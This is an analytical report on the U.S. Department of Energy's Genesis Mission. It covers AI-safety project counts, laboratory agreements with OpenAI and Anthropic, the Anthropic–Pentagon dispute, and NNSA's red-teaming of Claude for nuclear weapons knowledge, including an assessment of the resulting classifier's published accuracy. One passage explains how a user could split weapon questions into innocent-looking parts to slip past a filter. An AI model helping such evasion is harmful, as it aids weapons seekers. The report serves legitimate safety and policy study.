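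DOE selected 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory. In October DOE added 12 Phase II and six Phase I projects. These additions bring the count to 296, which leaves one project that DOE has not explained.

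The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists the original 26 challenges, all from DOE's own fields. Its longer list, *Genesis Mission*, adds ten on subjects such as children's cancer, veterans' health, biological threats and space. Four of the original nuclear topics appear to have become one, so the total rose by only seven. NNSA handles the security challenges, including those on weapons, outside the March competition.

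DOE also set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies and other members offer computing, software and expertise. It serves as a single point of contact and runs working groups, including one on developing and validating AI models. By November, its members had committed $2.5 billion in tools and computing.

### How many projects study AI's own reliability

Most Genesis projects use AI to study something else. In the July list published by the Department of Energy (2026), eight of the 278 project titles (just under 3%) name the security, robustness, evaluation or assurance of AI systems, or of research run by AI, as the main subject.

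| Lead institution | Subject, from the title |
|---|---|
| University of Arizona | Making AI-enabled scientific work robust against attack |
| Old Dominion University | Real-time guardrails that protect the integrity of AI-driven research |
| University of Arkansas | Robustness and resilience of AI models in power grids |
| North Carolina State University | Automated defense of research by AI agents |
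| Argonne National Laboratory | Tracing threats in Genesis projects through provenance records |
| University of Texas at Arlington | Trust and resilience where AI works with EPICS, control software for large scientific instruments |
| University of North Carolina at Charlotte | Assurance for AI-enabled computing, including agents' errors |
| University of North Dakota | Robustness of AI models that manage batteries |

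Three more projects come close to qualifying. Purdue's would trace the sources behind a scientific model, Charlotte's is about isolated computing enclaves, and the University of Hawaii's is about security and trust in time-critical science. Including them brings the share to 4%. The rule leaves out projects to build a "safe" or "robust" tool for some other purpose, such as running the power grid. Including those as well would roughly double the share again, to about 8%.

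The count covers the July list and nine of the 12 Phase II projects that the Department of Energy announced in October. None of those nine qualifies. Even if all ten remaining projects qualified, the strict count would be 18 of 297, or 6%.

None of the Genesis Mission's 33 challenges is devoted to making AI explainable, auditable or subject to human supervision. Several of the descriptions include these requirements, but only as part of another goal, such as building reactors or responding to a nuclear emergency.

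Titles are a crude measure, so the count does not show that DOE spends 3% of its AI effort on safety. A team building a reactor model may spend half its time checking the model's predictions without mentioning it in the title. A nine-month project counts the same as Prometheus, so the count is a poor guide to funding. It also leaves out ModCon's own evaluation work, NNSA's separate projects, anything classified, and laboratory programs outside Genesis.

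The count is better evidence of what DOE asked for and who responded. One of the 21 topics in the March competition was "Cybersecurity for AI-driven Science Workflows", but no matching topic covered whether models are reliable when nobody attacks them. Most of the eight titles are therefore about attacks. The Arizona Technology Council describes the University of Arizona project as protecting AI-enabled research from cyberattacks, with uses from fusion to climate science. Only the Charlotte project on agents' errors is plainly about assurance in the sense of catching unintentional mistakes. None of the titles mentions deception or unintended goals.

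Universities lead seven of the eight, even though laboratories lead almost a third of the whole July list. The work may involve laboratory partners and instruments, but it evidently doesn't need a laboratory in charge, and nothing in the titles suggests that it needs clearances or weapons data. This is useful AI security research that DOE can fund at almost any good engineering department.

### What Homeland Security brought

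The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate joined the Genesis Mission in July 2026. It contributes mainly to the challenge "Software Understanding for National Security", which is closer to assurance than any of the other 32. The challenge concerns old or purchased software that the government and critical infrastructure depend on but nobody can fully check. Its description cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults killed patients, and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation to gain footholds in American infrastructure.

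Experts now take such software apart largely by hand. They estimate that mature tools would make the work 10 to 100 times better but would take decades to build by traditional methods. Under the plan, AI agents would split a large question ("can this controller ever open the valve by itself?") into smaller ones, choose an analysis tool for each, and assemble the answers into a package of technical evidence. Homeland Security contributes a technical roadmap for the field, contact with the analysts who do the work, and secure facilities for sensitive datasets that commercial models can't otherwise use. DOE contributes its supercomputers and its experience in settings where failure has severe consequences.

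This design takes a sensible approach to assurance. The agents may guess, but they work with mathematical tools that can prove or refute some of their guesses, so people don't have to rely on the AI's judgment for everything. However, an agent that breaks the problem up badly may prove the wrong thing.

The challenge concerns software in general, and its methods would not transfer easily to a large AI model. An analyst can, at least in principle, follow the instructions in a conventional program, but a neural network's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, and no one has written a full specification of what a general chatbot should do. The tools could still check the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that decides which instruments an agent may control.

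### Safety dropped, or built into the engineering

The Genesis order does not include the phrase "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy," which appears in FASST's third pillar, or that pillar's aim of predicting unexpected behavior in large models.

One interpretation is that the administration dropped safety. The order is about speed and winning a race, the annual report has no place for describing failures, and the competition had a topic on attacks but none on unreliable models. Leaving out the word "safety" also has practical effects, because officials tend to fund and report on what an order requires. A laboratory scientist who wants to study deceptive models can't cite any line in this order for support.

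The other reading is that safety became part of the engineering. The order requires provenance records, access controls and a review of the standards for robotic laboratories, which are more concrete than anything in the pillar. ModCon has teams for evaluation and for safety and security, even though the order didn't call for them. Scientists also have their own reasons to check a model, since a false discovery will eventually embarrass them. The pillar was mostly a plan to build models, so it had less safety work to drop than readers might expect from its title.

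The second reading is convincing for AI security, where the order is stronger than the pillar was. It is plausible for assurance, but will remain unproven until DOE publishes what ModCon's teams test and what happens to models that fail. It doesn't hold for research on unexpected behavior in large models, because neither the order nor the 33 challenges provide for that research, and access controls and provenance records can't replace it. The order also omits testing for misuse, but the laboratories had another way to do it, since NNSA had begun such tests before the Genesis Mission.

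## Agreements between the laboratories and frontier AI developers

Thoroughly red teaming a commercial model, or running one on a classified computer, usually requires some help from the company that built it. The laboratories get this help through several kinds of agreement. Most of these are primarily about using AI, and some don't cover testing at all. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that didn't involve DOE put the company's agreements in doubt.

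### Four kinds of agreement

- **Memorandum of understanding.** This records what two parties intend to do together. It normally commits no money and creates no duty that a court would enforce, so either side can walk away.
- **Cooperative research and development agreement.** This is a binding contract for joint research, under a law from the 1980s. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but it can't pay the company. The company can contribute money as well. The contract lists each side's tasks and settles who will own any inventions. It can also keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years, so a test result may stay unpublished even if it contains no secrets.
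- **Paid use.** The laboratory buys accounts or computing time and accepts the company's terms, which may rule out some purposes. Many such terms also forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which is exactly what a red team tries to do, so testers need separate permission.
- **Donated access.** The company gives away accounts or credits and decides who gets them and for how long. A pledge in a press release binds it much less than a contract would.

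None of these agreements automatically requires a company to fix a flaw that a laboratory finds, or the laboratory to publish it. The parties can write such duties into a research agreement or a purchase contract.

### The 24 organizations of December 2025

On December 18, 2025, DOE announced that 24 organizations had joined the Genesis Mission by signing memorandums of understanding, the least binding of the four forms of agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), they qualified either by having a relevant project with DOE or its laboratories, or just by answering a DOE request for information.

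| Main business | Signatories |
|---|---|
| General AI models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Chips, computers and data centers | AMD, Armada, Cerebras, Dell, Groq, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel, Nvidia |
| AI for science and engineering | Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus, Radical AI |
| Software, consulting and prize competitions | Accenture, DrivenData, Palantir, XPRIZE |

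(Project Prometheus is a company, not Idaho National Laboratory's reactor project of the same name.)

The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called the memorandums "24 new research partnerships". DOE's own phrase, "organizations interested in collaborating", is more accurate, because Radical AI, a New York startup with a robotic laboratory, had no active project with DOE when it signed. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* reports that the company's chief executive said it "went back and forth" over the wording to fit its specialty, so the memorandums aren't all identical. DOE's announcement didn't include their texts.

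The companies mainly planned to help scientists use AI. OpenAI would put its models into laboratory research, and Anthropic would supply Claude and a dedicated engineering team to build agents and other tools, according to Reuters' *US Energy Department Signs AI Collaboration Deals with Big Tech* (2025). The article mentions no safety testing by either company.

A memorandum can still lead to a firmer commitment. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) notes that DOE later required large teams applying for Genesis money to include a private partner. Companies that already had contacts at the laboratories presumably had an advantage.

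### OpenAI's models on Venado

Venado is a Los Alamos supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator. It began running unclassified research in 2024, including studies of materials and disease.

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI agreed to install o1 or a similar reasoning model on the Venado supercomputer, working with Microsoft. (Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer.) The same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. The laboratory moved it within months. By August 28, Venado was running a newer model, o3, according to a second announcement by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

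The laboratory planned to use Venado to study how plutonium ages and work on "effective guardrails against biological threats", among other things. NNSA's acting head, Teresa Robbins, described more routine uses of AI at the agency, such as analyzing diagnostic data, improving experiment design and running facilities.

Los Alamos describes Venado as a shared resource for researchers at the three weapons laboratories. Because Venado's network is classified, they presumably need a clearance and a national security reason to use it. That would exclude most of DOE's scientists and nearly all outside researchers who study AI safety.

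The announcements don't specify who controls the model's weights, but a copy must be inside the classified network because the model runs on Venado's own chips. OpenAI can't update that copy remotely, so new versions can arrive late. In August, Los Alamos called o3 OpenAI's "latest" reasoning model three weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-5.

It is unclear from the setup what Los Alamos staff may do with their copy of OpenAI's model. OpenAI could have delivered it in a protected form or forbidden them by contract to examine it. If staff can examine the model, they can run tests that outsiders rarely get to run, such as studying its internal calculations or retraining it to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally display. If they can only type in questions, they can learn about as much as any paying customer, though they can also ask secret questions.

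OpenAI also kept some involvement in how the laboratories use the model. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. It didn't explain whether it could refuse a use it objected to. A year later, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over much the same question.

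### The AI Jam Session

A month after the Venado agreement, on February 28, 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying OpenAI's models, including o3-mini, on problems from their own fields. OpenAI and the laboratories had planned for 1,000. The scientists brought more than 4,000 research questions and entered more than 20,000 prompts (about 13 per person), according to OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"*. Subjects ranged from weather prediction to nuclear forensics.

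An event like this could produce good evidence about reliability, because specialists know which answers in their field are wrong and many of their problems don't appear in any public benchmark. But participants chose their own questions, and a single day leaves little time to check a difficult answer. The event was also a test of how useful the models were, so nobody was trying to get them to help with a weapon.

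OpenAI later wrote that the participants had "provided structured feedback". Neither of its two accounts of the day includes an error rate, a list of failures or any change the company made as a result. Some of this could have been published, since Los Alamos had released a report on an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, in October 2024. The session is good evidence that the laboratories' scientists were interested in AI, but little can be concluded from it about how far they could trust AI.

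### What OpenAI promised in July 2026

At the Genesis summit on July 22, 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced contributions from consortium members. OpenAI itemized its contributions in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026).

| Commitment | Recipients | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million in access to Codex, a coding agent | About 2,000 Genesis researchers at laboratories and universities | Daily research work |
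| $3 million in API credits, which let other software call OpenAI's models | Two large research campaigns | Superconductors, and a survey of which scientific problems AI can already help solve |
| Up to $10 million of API use for $2.5 million | Participating researchers | More use of the models |
| GPT-Rosalind, a model specialized in biology | Selected laboratory researchers with eligible projects | Biology research |
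| Early access to selected models and features | "Trusted" laboratory leaders | Preparing workflows, evaluations and infrastructure |
| Access to advanced cyber abilities | Selected laboratory cybersecurity researchers | Defensive research and protection of critical systems |

Every item with a dollar figure is for ordinary scientific use. The Codex money comes to about $2,000 per researcher. The API offer is a 75% discount, and discounts are also a common way to win customers.

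Early access is the most useful item for safety research because testers can find problems while the company still has time to fix them before release. But OpenAI offers it so that the laboratories can use new models "effectively", and "evaluations" could mean only checking how good a model is at chemistry. OpenAI did not promise to delay a release if a laboratory found something alarming.

Researchers would use the cyber access to find weaknesses in power grids or laboratory networks with AI before an attacker does. They would also learn something about the model's hacking abilities, but measuring those abilities isn't the purpose. The survey of scientific problems would also show what AI can do, which matters to anyone worried about misuse, although OpenAI presents it as a guide for researchers and governments on where AI can advance science.

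OpenAI's contribution grew to $200 million by October, FedScoop reported. The July list remains the better guide to what the laboratories' scientists actually receive.

### The break with Anthropic

DOE first bought Claude in 2024 and became a substantial customer of Anthropic. In July 2025, Livermore offered Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000 for work that included nuclear deterrence, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. Lawrence Berkeley also had Claude, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). NNSA had also worked with Anthropic on a nuclear classifier.

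The dispute was over Anthropic's separate contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the later sequence, from the court's opinion:

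- **February 24.** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept.
- **February 26.** Anthropic refused.
- **March 3.** Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" in his department's systems.
- **March 6.** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

President Trump had gone further on February 27, posting on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*. That included DOE, which had no dispute with the company.

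Agencies had little information beyond the post, and they reacted very differently. The Department of Health and Human Services turned Claude off within hours, and staff lost saved conversations and code, according to The Hill's *Nobody really knows* (2026). The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, ended a low-cost government-wide deal through which some national laboratories had used Claude, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). DOE moved more slowly. An NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (March 6, 2026). DOE gave the same answer 11 days later.

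Neither statement explained what would happen to the nuclear safety work. The president's post made no exception for testing, so taken literally, it would have stopped NNSA from checking whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, even though the public could still use Claude.

A second problem was that several laboratories do paid work for the Pentagon, and Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) found that federally funded laboratories didn't know whether using Claude to summarize papers or fix code would put their Pentagon work at risk. Some compliance teams froze new uses of Claude or separated accounts by contract. Amodei replied that the formal notice was much narrower, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to *Pentagon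 officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

A preliminary injunction then paused the phase-out at civilian agencies. By July, Idaho, Livermore and Pacific Northwest were piloting Claude for coding, and DOE was using it to draft documents. "Claude … everybody wants it," DOE's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*. She said DOE was "grandfathered in" because of its 2024 purchase. But the episode had made DOE wary of depending on a single company. By then, DOE employees could also use Google's Gemini, and the department was adding OpenAI's models.

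(The government also restricted Anthropic's newest models for several weeks over cybersecurity concerns. It lifted those restrictions by July 1, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). That was a separate dispute.)

### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under a law meant to protect the defense industry. She also threw out Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with the company. Lin called the government's actions "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). One of her reasons was that the government was itself using Mythos, another Anthropic model. Press reports had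 said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using it (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026).

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which is based on a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

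The appeals court's ruling concerns the Pentagon's systems and doesn't require DOE to do anything. On October 8 the White House listed Anthropic among the companies committing resources to the Genesis consortium. DOE is therefore accepting help from a company that the Pentagon excludes as a security risk. A laboratory can apparently use Claude for DOE's own work but would be wise to keep it out of any project that the Pentagon pays for.

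The Pentagon argued that the military has its own rules for using what it buys, and that a supplier shouldn't "insert itself into the chain of command". Officials said that terms like "mass surveillance" have many gray areas, and that they couldn't negotiate each case with a private company. The appeals court accepted a more technical concern, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform certain national security functions.

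Anthropic answered that it wanted two narrow limits on broad kinds of use and no say in operations. Amodei argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for weapons that fire without human involvement. The company's supporters argued that Congress wrote the supply chain rules to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries. A group of former defense officials, including a former CIA director, called the designation "a profound departure from its intended purpose". The Pentagon signed with OpenAI within hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included similar principles on surveillance and the use of force.

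The Pentagon surely has the right to turn down a product whose terms it dislikes, but its dislike of the terms was a poor reason to make civilian scientists stop using Claude to write code. Katsas's concern is serious, but it applies to any developer that can change a model after selling it, including OpenAI. The concern is weaker for a model on an isolated network like Venado's, which changes only when someone installs an update. Laboratory staff could also test each update first, if their agreement allows it.

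### Customer, partner and tester

A laboratory can have several relationships with one company at once. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models for its own research, has assessed their reasoning, and has worked with the company on biological risk. Livermore's staff use Claude every day, while NNSA, which oversees the laboratory, tests the model. These overlapping roles make it harder for a laboratory to meet its duty to be objective.

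Early access to models is probably a bigger concern than money. A few million dollars in credits is unlikely to influence a laboratory that spends billions a year. But OpenAI decides which laboratory leaders are "trusted" enough to see a model early, and a tester who embarrasses the company might worry about losing that access. Laboratory managers who have just given thousands of employees a chatbot may also not want to hear that it is unsafe. These incentives don't show that any laboratory has softened a finding.

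Defenders of the arrangement reply that outsiders can't test what they can't access. This reply is strong for nuclear weapons, because the developer lacks the secret knowledge and NNSA's experts can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* makes this case by pointing to the "complementary strengths of industry and government". Anthropic also promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it.

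Testers have to work with the company because they need access, but that doesn't explain why the same laboratory managers should oversee the testing, buy the product and accept free credits. DOE could pay for testing with government money and put the testers in a group with no role in buying AI. It could also settle in writing, before a test begins, who will see the results and how long the company may delay their publication.

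The president's February 2026 order banning the company's products threatened the testing because it didn't exempt safety tests, though it could have. Testing that was independent of the company would still have been exposed to this order.

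## Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge

Nearly everyone who can judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is correct works or has worked for a government, and the law limits what they can tell an AI company. NNSA has therefore tested Anthropic's model Claude. It also helped Anthropic build a nuclear classifier, software that labels conversations with Claude as worrying or harmless. Anthropic has published figures on how well the classifier works, but not what NNSA learned about Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

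### Why a company can't write its own answer key

Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, a rule lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule would apply even to a Princeton undergraduate who worked out a design alone. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, DOE can remove data from the category once it finds that publication would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security".

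Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and the section after it, acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Sharing it with that intent can bring a life sentence, and sharing it with only "reason to believe" that somebody will use it for either purpose can bring ten years. A company's safety team that writes test questions has no such intent, so it would not break these laws simply by collecting possible answers about bombs, though it would have to be careful about who saw them.

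DOE's regulations also make the doctrine less strict for private people. Under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information produced without a government contract. They must do so in writing, and DOE must announce the decision, though it can leave out the details. But under the same regulations, new information that fits the definition is presumed classified until DOE decides otherwise. A cautious company would therefore treat a plausible bomb design as secret from the start.

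The bigger obstacle is that the company has no way to verify its answers:

- People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm whether suspected Restricted Data in the open literature is accurate, or even whether it is secret. If a company hired a retired weapons designer, that person couldn't tell colleagues whether Claude had repeated a correct secret or a popular mistake.
- A leak doesn't automatically declassify anything. A training set copied from the web may already contain Restricted Data, and nobody with a clearance may tell the company which pages to remove.
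- Anyone who wants to publish material that may contain Restricted Data must have DOE review it first. This applies to private companies too, so a developer with a really good nuclear test could not simply post the results.

A company can still write questions from textbooks. The regulations presume that basic physics, civilian reactors (apart from uranium enrichment) and the general effects of nuclear explosions are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data. The company can therefore test its model thoroughly on the unclassified topics, but it has less unclassified material to check answers against as the questions get more dangerous.

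### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the doctrine against *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, had visited weapons plants with DOE's permission, interviewed people there and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent his draft to DOE to check its technical accuracy. DOE replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine decided to publish the article unchanged, and the government sued.

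In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) blocked publication of the article. He accepted that it probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists, but he thought it might let a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He also reasoned that a later court could reverse a mistaken ban, while mistakenly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

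The injunction lasted about six months. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter in which an amateur researcher described much the same ideas, and the government dropped its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

Because the case ended this way, no higher court decided whether the born secret doctrine violates the First Amendment. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent for classification decisions. Other judges may well find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Warren also found that the article contained ideas that were not public anywhere. He therefore didn't need to decide whether the Act covers a new arrangement of entirely public facts,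 which is often closer to what a chatbot produces.

DOE's lawsuit publicly confirmed that Morland had got it roughly right. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained about this in a letter to Senator John Glenn, and DOE classified the letter. NNSA would create the same problem by announcing that Claude had correctly answered a particular question about bomb design, since anyone could then ask Claude that question and trust the answer.

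### How the law might apply to an AI model

Zhang and Henderson argue that courts could extend Warren's reasoning to AI. If a model outputs instructions for a bomb, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the instructions from public sources. DOE could then subpoena the model's outputs, and the Attorney General could ask a court to block the model's release.

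They also distinguish models by how the developer releases them. A company that keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers can filter its output, so perhaps only particular answers would be secret. If the company publishes the weights, users can remove the filters. If nuclear secrets can be recovered from those weights, Zhang and Henderson think the model itself, or part of it, might be born secret from the moment training put the secrets there.

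Zhang and Henderson rate the chance that a developer would be liable for such outputs as "high", which seems too strong. Warren relied on his finding that parts of the article were new to the public. Prosecutors would also have to show intent or "reason to believe", and under DOE's current regulations the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would first have to sign a decision about privately produced information. On intent, Zhang and Henderson respond that Warren largely assumed it once he had decided that the article was harmful. They add that developers have publicly warned of nuclear risks from their own models, which could make it hard for those developers to claim ignorance later.

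If Zhang and Henderson are right, the law discourages companies from testing their models for nuclear knowledge. A developer that tests its model and reports concerns creates evidence against itself, while one that never tests can say it didn't know. Working with NNSA reduces this risk because the government does the testing. Zhang and Henderson want DOE to publish guidance on when Restricted Data rules might apply to a model and how developers should test for this. They note that large companies can settle these questions privately with officials, which smaller developers would find harder.

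The Act might also prevent states from regulating the same risk. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of large models liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think federal law may already occupy the field of nuclear information, which would leave only the federal government able to set the rules.

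### Harmless facts that become secret together

DOE can classify a combination of facts even if each one is public. The Code of Federal Regulations describes two ways this happens. In "association", two or more unclassified facts make a classified statement when combined in a specific way. In "compilation", a large number of unclassified items become worth protecting because of how they are selected or arranged, or how complete the set is.

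As an analogy, a list of the guards who work on Tuesday nights and a list of the guards trained on the alarm are each harmless alone. But a burglar with both lists can work out whether anyone in the building on a Tuesday night knows how to use the alarm.

Language models make this problem harder because much of what they do is select and combine scattered facts. Warren noted that Morland needed skill to recognize what was relevant and to ask the right questions. A model can supply some of that skill to someone who lacks it. The user can also split the work into many innocent-looking questions, so that no single answer would trigger a filter, and can ask some of them on another company's chatbot.

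A developer can't solve this by reading the rules more carefully, because the detailed rules are in DOE's classification guides, and agencies must limit even the unclassified guides to people who need them. Where no guide covers a compilation of Restricted Data, the director of DOE's Office of Classification decides. If a company wrote 500 test questions on nuclear topics, each of them unclassified, DOE could still consider the full set with its answers secret.

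### From red teaming to a classifier

NNSA and Anthropic had to work together without revealing NNSA's secrets or the conversations of Anthropic's users. The work had six steps.

NNSA began testing in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. Amazon Web Services helped prepare Claude for government use, and NNSA worked with it in a Top Secret environment. Testers there can enter questions that contain classified information and record whether the answers are right. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

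NNSA staff spent about a year red-teaming Claude, trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. During the pilot, which ran to February 2025, they moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose what they found, but told Axios it would share findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

**3. Writing indicators.** NNSA used what it had learned to list signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. This step moved knowledge out of the secure environment, but it must have made the list less precise, because NNSA had to leave out any indicator that would itself reveal a secret.

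**4. Building the classifier.** Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a real-time classifier, which Anthropic compares to a spam filter. It classifies conversations by their apparent topic. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it can check whether Claude's answers are correct, which would require the knowledge that NNSA kept to itself.

To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate several hundred artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300 and reports that Anthropic used artificial prompts to protect users' privacy. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

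When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it was already running on a share of real conversations with Claude. Anthropic called it an "experimental addition" to its safeguards and did not publish the share.

The first two steps measure the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, and the last four produce a classifier for monitoring its users. All the published figures concern the classifier, and even perfect accuracy would not show how much useful knowledge of nuclear weapons the model has.

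### What the published figures leave out

Anthropic reported three results from the artificial prompts.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 94.8% detection rate | The share of worrying prompts that the classifier flagged | How it copes with people who disguise their questions |
| Zero false positives | It flagged none of the harmless prompts | How many harmless prompts there were |
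| 96.2% accuracy | The share of all prompts that it labeled correctly | The mix of prompts, which is very different in real use |

At this detection rate, the classifier labeled 5.2% of the worrying prompts as harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* initially described this error as harmless conversations being labeled harmful, but later corrected it. The difference matters because missing a possible weapon builder is more serious than flagging a student's harmless question.

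All three figures may also make the classifier look somewhat better than it is. The worrying prompts and the classifier's indicators both derived from NNSA's examples, so the test resembled what Anthropic had built the classifier to catch. Anthropic tested and adjusted the classifier repeatedly, and it didn't report whether the final figures come from prompts it had held back until the end. Developers normally hold some back because a classifier tends to do better on the examples used to adjust it than on new ones.

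Accuracy, the figure reported in headlines, is the least useful of the three. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were worrying, a classifier that labeled every conversation harmless would be 99.99% accurate but miss every worrying one.

Anthropic did not report the number of harmless prompts, but the accuracy figure allows an estimate. There were no false positives, so every error was a missed worrying prompt. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the worrying ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were worrying and about 27% were harmless. If the test had 300 prompts, that would be about 220 worrying and 80 harmless.

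The detection rate is based on 220 worrying prompts, which makes it fairly reliable for prompts of that kind. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is between 91% and 97%. The 80 harmless prompts provide much weaker evidence about false alarms.

### How much zero false alarms can prove

If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *p* of harmless conversations, the chance that it gets through *n* harmless prompts without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a test shows zero errors in *n* trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level.

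With 80 harmless prompts, the limit is 3/80, or 3.75%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects could produce up to 37,500 false alarms. The worrying prompts don't count toward *n* because they don't show how the classifier treats harmless ones. Using all 300 prompts would wrongly lower the limit to 1%, or 10,000 false alarms.

The real rate may be far below this limit. The table shows how different rates would affect the people who have to read the flagged conversations. It assumes 100 worrying conversations alongside the million harmless ones. The figure of 100 and the first three rates are invented for the example, but the detection rate is the published one.

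| False alarm rate | False alarms | Worrying conversations caught | Share of flags that are worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (assumed) | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% (assumed) | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 1% (assumed) | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 3.75% (the test's upper limit) | 37,500 | 95 | 0.25% |

In the first row, a reviewer finds something worrying in half of the flagged conversations. In the last row, it is one in 400, and reading them all would take one person about a year and a half, assuming also that each takes five minutes. The test can't distinguish well between these situations, because even a classifier with a 1% false alarm rate would have a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80 harmless prompts.

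To show that the rate is below 0.01%, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts and find no errors. That is feasible, and most of the work wouldn't require NNSA. A physics teacher can confirm that a homework question about reactors is harmless, so cleared staff would be needed mainly for borderline cases.

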